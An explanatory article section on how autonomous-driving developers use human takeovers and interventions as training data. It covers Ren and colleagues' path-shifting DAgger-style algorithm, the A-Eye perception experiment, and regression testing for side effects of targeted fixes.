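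A takeover is an ambiguous label because the recording shows that the driver intervened, but not what the car got wrong, if anything. Suppose a driver brakes as a child appears beside a parked van. The car may have missed the child, detected the child but wrongly predicted that they would stay on the pavement, or been about to brake a second later than the driver liked.

The takeovers in Ren and colleagues' raw data mainly involved navigation (35.8%), lane changes (33.5%) and obstacle avoidance (22.3%), so many probably had nothing to do with a missed or phantom object. The researchers also reconstructed 587 scenes from takeovers and let the original model drive. It passed automated checks for collisions and other failures in 71% of them. Some of those takeovers may have been unnecessary, but the checks would miss some reasons for taking over, such as a missed turn or an uncomfortably close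 pass.

To diagnose the fault, an engineer can compare the car's decoded object list with the recorded scene and test which objects affected the path. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) does the second part by erasing a pedestrian from the camera images and lidar data and measuring how far the planned path moves. It compares this with the effect of changing the lighting, which shouldn't alter the correct plan. The results suggest where to look:

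| What the engineer finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The pedestrian is missing from the object list, and erasing them doesn't change the path | Perception missed them |
| The pedestrian is on the list, but erasing them doesn't change the path | The planner isn't using the detection |
| Erasing the pedestrian changes the path, but the car would still have hit them | Prediction or planning was wrong |
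| The car would have stopped safely anyway | The driver preferred to brake earlier |

This evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, because a decoder can miss a pedestrian that the features represent, and image editing can leave traces. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a separate detector still found the pedestrian in 8.5% of the edited images.

A driver's voice note can help fill in what the recording leaves out. "It was going to hit the cyclist" identifies what worried the driver, and "I just wanted more room" suggests a personal preference. But a driver who says "it didn't see her" is guessing, because a car that missed the cyclist can look the same from the driver's seat as one that detected her but planned badly. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer distinguish descriptions given after an event from instructions given before it. They have collected both, but haven't yet reported which is better for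 training.

A remote assistant's answer can be a more precise training label, because the question the car sends usually specifies an object and a property, such as whether a school bus's signals are active. The answer can be paired directly with the images that prompted the question. But mistakes the car makes without requesting help produce no such labels, and a wrong answer produces a wrong label. If Waymo trained on the "No" from Austin without checking it, the software could learn to treat flashing lights as inactive.

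### An algorithm for learning from interventions

The classic method for learning from a model's own mistakes is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The model drives, and an expert supplies the right action for the situations it gets into. Developers add those examples to the training data, retrain the model, and repeat. This teaches the model to recover from situations that a good driver would rarely be in.

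Human takeovers provide similar examples, but they often come late. If a driver brakes at the last moment and the model copies the whole recording, it learns to brake at the last moment too. Ren and colleagues' algorithm tries to work out what the car should have done a few seconds earlier:

1. **Move the human correction earlier.** At each moment, the algorithm takes the car's recorded path and makes five copies in which the correction starts between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds sooner. If p(t) is the recorded position t seconds from now and Δ is the shift, the new path is p(t + Δ) − p(Δ). With a shift of 2 seconds, braking that began 3 seconds from now begins after 1 second. If a shifted path starts at a very different speed or heading from the car's, the algorithm replaces it with a random variation of the recorded path.

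2. **Add other possible paths.** The original model proposes 32 paths, and the algorithm makes three random variations of each. Together with the five shifted copies, this gives 133 alternatives to the recorded path. They are useful when the human correction was unnecessary or wouldn't have worked earlier.

3. **Train a second network to score the paths.** In normal driving, this network learns to prefer the alternative closest to what the car or driver actually did. In the 6 seconds before a takeover, that lesson counts only a tenth as much, and an extra penalty applies: log(1 + e^(r − a)). Here r is the score of the recorded path and a is a kind of average score for the alternatives. If r is 2 and a is 1, the penalty is 1.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 0.31. Training therefore lowers the score of driving that led to a takeover.

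4. **Choose new training targets.** Within those 6 seconds, the algorithm replaces the recorded path with the best alternative if its score is more than 0.1 higher. It leaves all other driving unchanged.

5. **Retrain the driving model.** The model learns to produce the new target paths and to select them over its other proposals. The second network isn't needed in the car, so the update doesn't slow the driving software down.

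Ren and colleagues tested the result in closed-loop simulation, using scenes reconstructed from takeovers that they had kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of scenes each version passed.

| Type of scene | Original model | Copying the recordings | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.9 | 84.9 | 92.7 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4 | 78.9 | 82.5 |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8 | 38.8 | 51.0 |
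| Junction | 67.7 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6 | 63.8 | 72.3 |
| All scenes | 70.9 | 75.3 | 81.6 |

In one scene, the original model braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian, while the retrained model braked earlier, at about 3.8 m/s², and avoided the collision. However, other traffic in the simulator followed its recorded path and couldn't react to the car's new behaviour.

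Retraining changed only the parts of the model that propose and select paths, not the perception features. This can make a car brake sooner for a pedestrian whom those features already represent. If the features don't represent the pedestrian at all, the planner can't respond to them, and engineers need to retrain perception as well. Ren and colleagues plan to extend their method to the whole model.

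*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit. Combining DAgger with training that favours the expert's action over the model's raised a driving score in closed-loop simulation from 61.8 to 71.4. The expert was a program with perfect knowledge of the simulated scene, so its interventions were more consistent than a person's. Even so, improvement levelled off after four rounds. The underlying model could detect traffic lights but didn't explicitly recognise their colour, and more examples of what to do at a junction couldn't fully make up for that.

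### Driving with the network's eyes

In *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) of the University of Wuppertal collected interventions that can be traced more directly to perception. They connected two sets of driving controls to the same simulated car. One person drove seeing only the speed, the traffic light phase and a network's output, which coloured each part of the scene by class. A second person saw the normal view and could take over at any time.

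The driver knew how to drive but had to rely on the network's picture of the road. If the driver headed towards a pedestrian, the network had probably failed to show the pedestrian clearly. When the second person intervened, the simulator saved the previous 3 seconds. Afterwards the operators recorded the reason, and "boredom" was one of the options.

Kowol and colleagues stopped the network's training early so that it would make more mistakes. The second person intervened once every 3.34 kilometres on average. The researchers selected 50 cases involving pedestrians and used the resulting 1,500 images to replace the same number in the original training data.

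They then fully trained new networks and tested them on 21 further dangerous scenes from the simulator. To check that any benefit didn't come just from seeing more pedestrians, they also trained networks on ordinary scenes with about as many pedestrian pixels. The table gives the overlap between the pixels each network labelled as pedestrian and the actual pedestrian pixels, averaged over five experiments, where 1 is perfect.

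| Training data | Dangerous scenes | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.460 | 0.494 |
| Extra pedestrians | 0.540 | 0.559 |
| Scenes from interventions | 0.568 | 0.538 |

On dangerous scenes, the intervention data improved pedestrian detection by 0.108 over the original data. Extra pedestrians alone accounted for 0.080 of that, so choosing scenes through interventions added a modest gain of about 0.028. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between experiments. The 2.19% gain in its text matches the improvement over the original data for all classes rather than for pedestrians.

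The method is better suited to finding objects the network missed than objects it wrongly detected. With practice, the drivers learned to ignore small patches that the network wrongly coloured as people or vehicles, because they knew from earlier images that nothing was there, but a real planner might have braked for them. The experiment also tested a separate perception network, so it shows how to find useful training scenes but not whether an end-to-end model would drive better after learning from them.

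### When a fix makes something else worse

The Wuppertal results also show a drawback of targeted fixes. On ordinary scenes, the network trained on interventions detected pedestrians slightly less well than the one trained on extra pedestrians. The same features and weights handle many situations, so changing them for one can affect others. The software update behind Waymo's school bus recall had a similar side effect on the road.

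An overall score can hide such losses. In Ren and colleagues' tests, a model trained simply to copy the recordings passed 26 more scenes overall, but it failed five more scenes with vehicles cutting in and one more with an obstacle to get around. Those losses are small enough to be due to chance, but if they are real, late human reactions may have taught the model to wait too long.

Developers look for these losses with regression tests, in which the old and new versions drive the same scenes. They need to count both the scenes the new version fixes and the scenes it breaks. Suppose the old version passes 950 of 1,000 scenes and the new one passes 960. The new version may have fixed 25 scenes and broken 15, and some of those 15 could involve pedestrians. Engineers can examine each new failure and block the release if a serious one remains.

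The collection should include the scene that prompted the fix, altered versions of it and plenty of ordinary driving. If a car has learned to stop for a child beside a van, developers can move the child, change the lighting, and remove the child to check that the car hasn't just learned to stop for vans. Ren and colleagues tested driving only in scenes from takeovers, so their tests can't show whether the new model also became worse, or needlessly cautious, on easy roads.

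Replacing fewer training targets can also help. When Ren and colleagues let their algorithm replace targets much more freely, it replaced 78% of those before takeovers instead of 34%, and the pass rate fell from 81.4% to 79.4%.

No collection of test scenes covers everything. If an update breaks one ordinary scene in 10,000, a test with 3,000 random scenes has about a 74% chance of missing the problem, while a large fleet could meet it every day. Developers can therefore run the new version on ordinary drives without letting it control the car, and examine the moments when its planned path differs from the old version's. They can then release it to a small part of the fleet first, so that a new misreading affects fewer cars before someone notices it.
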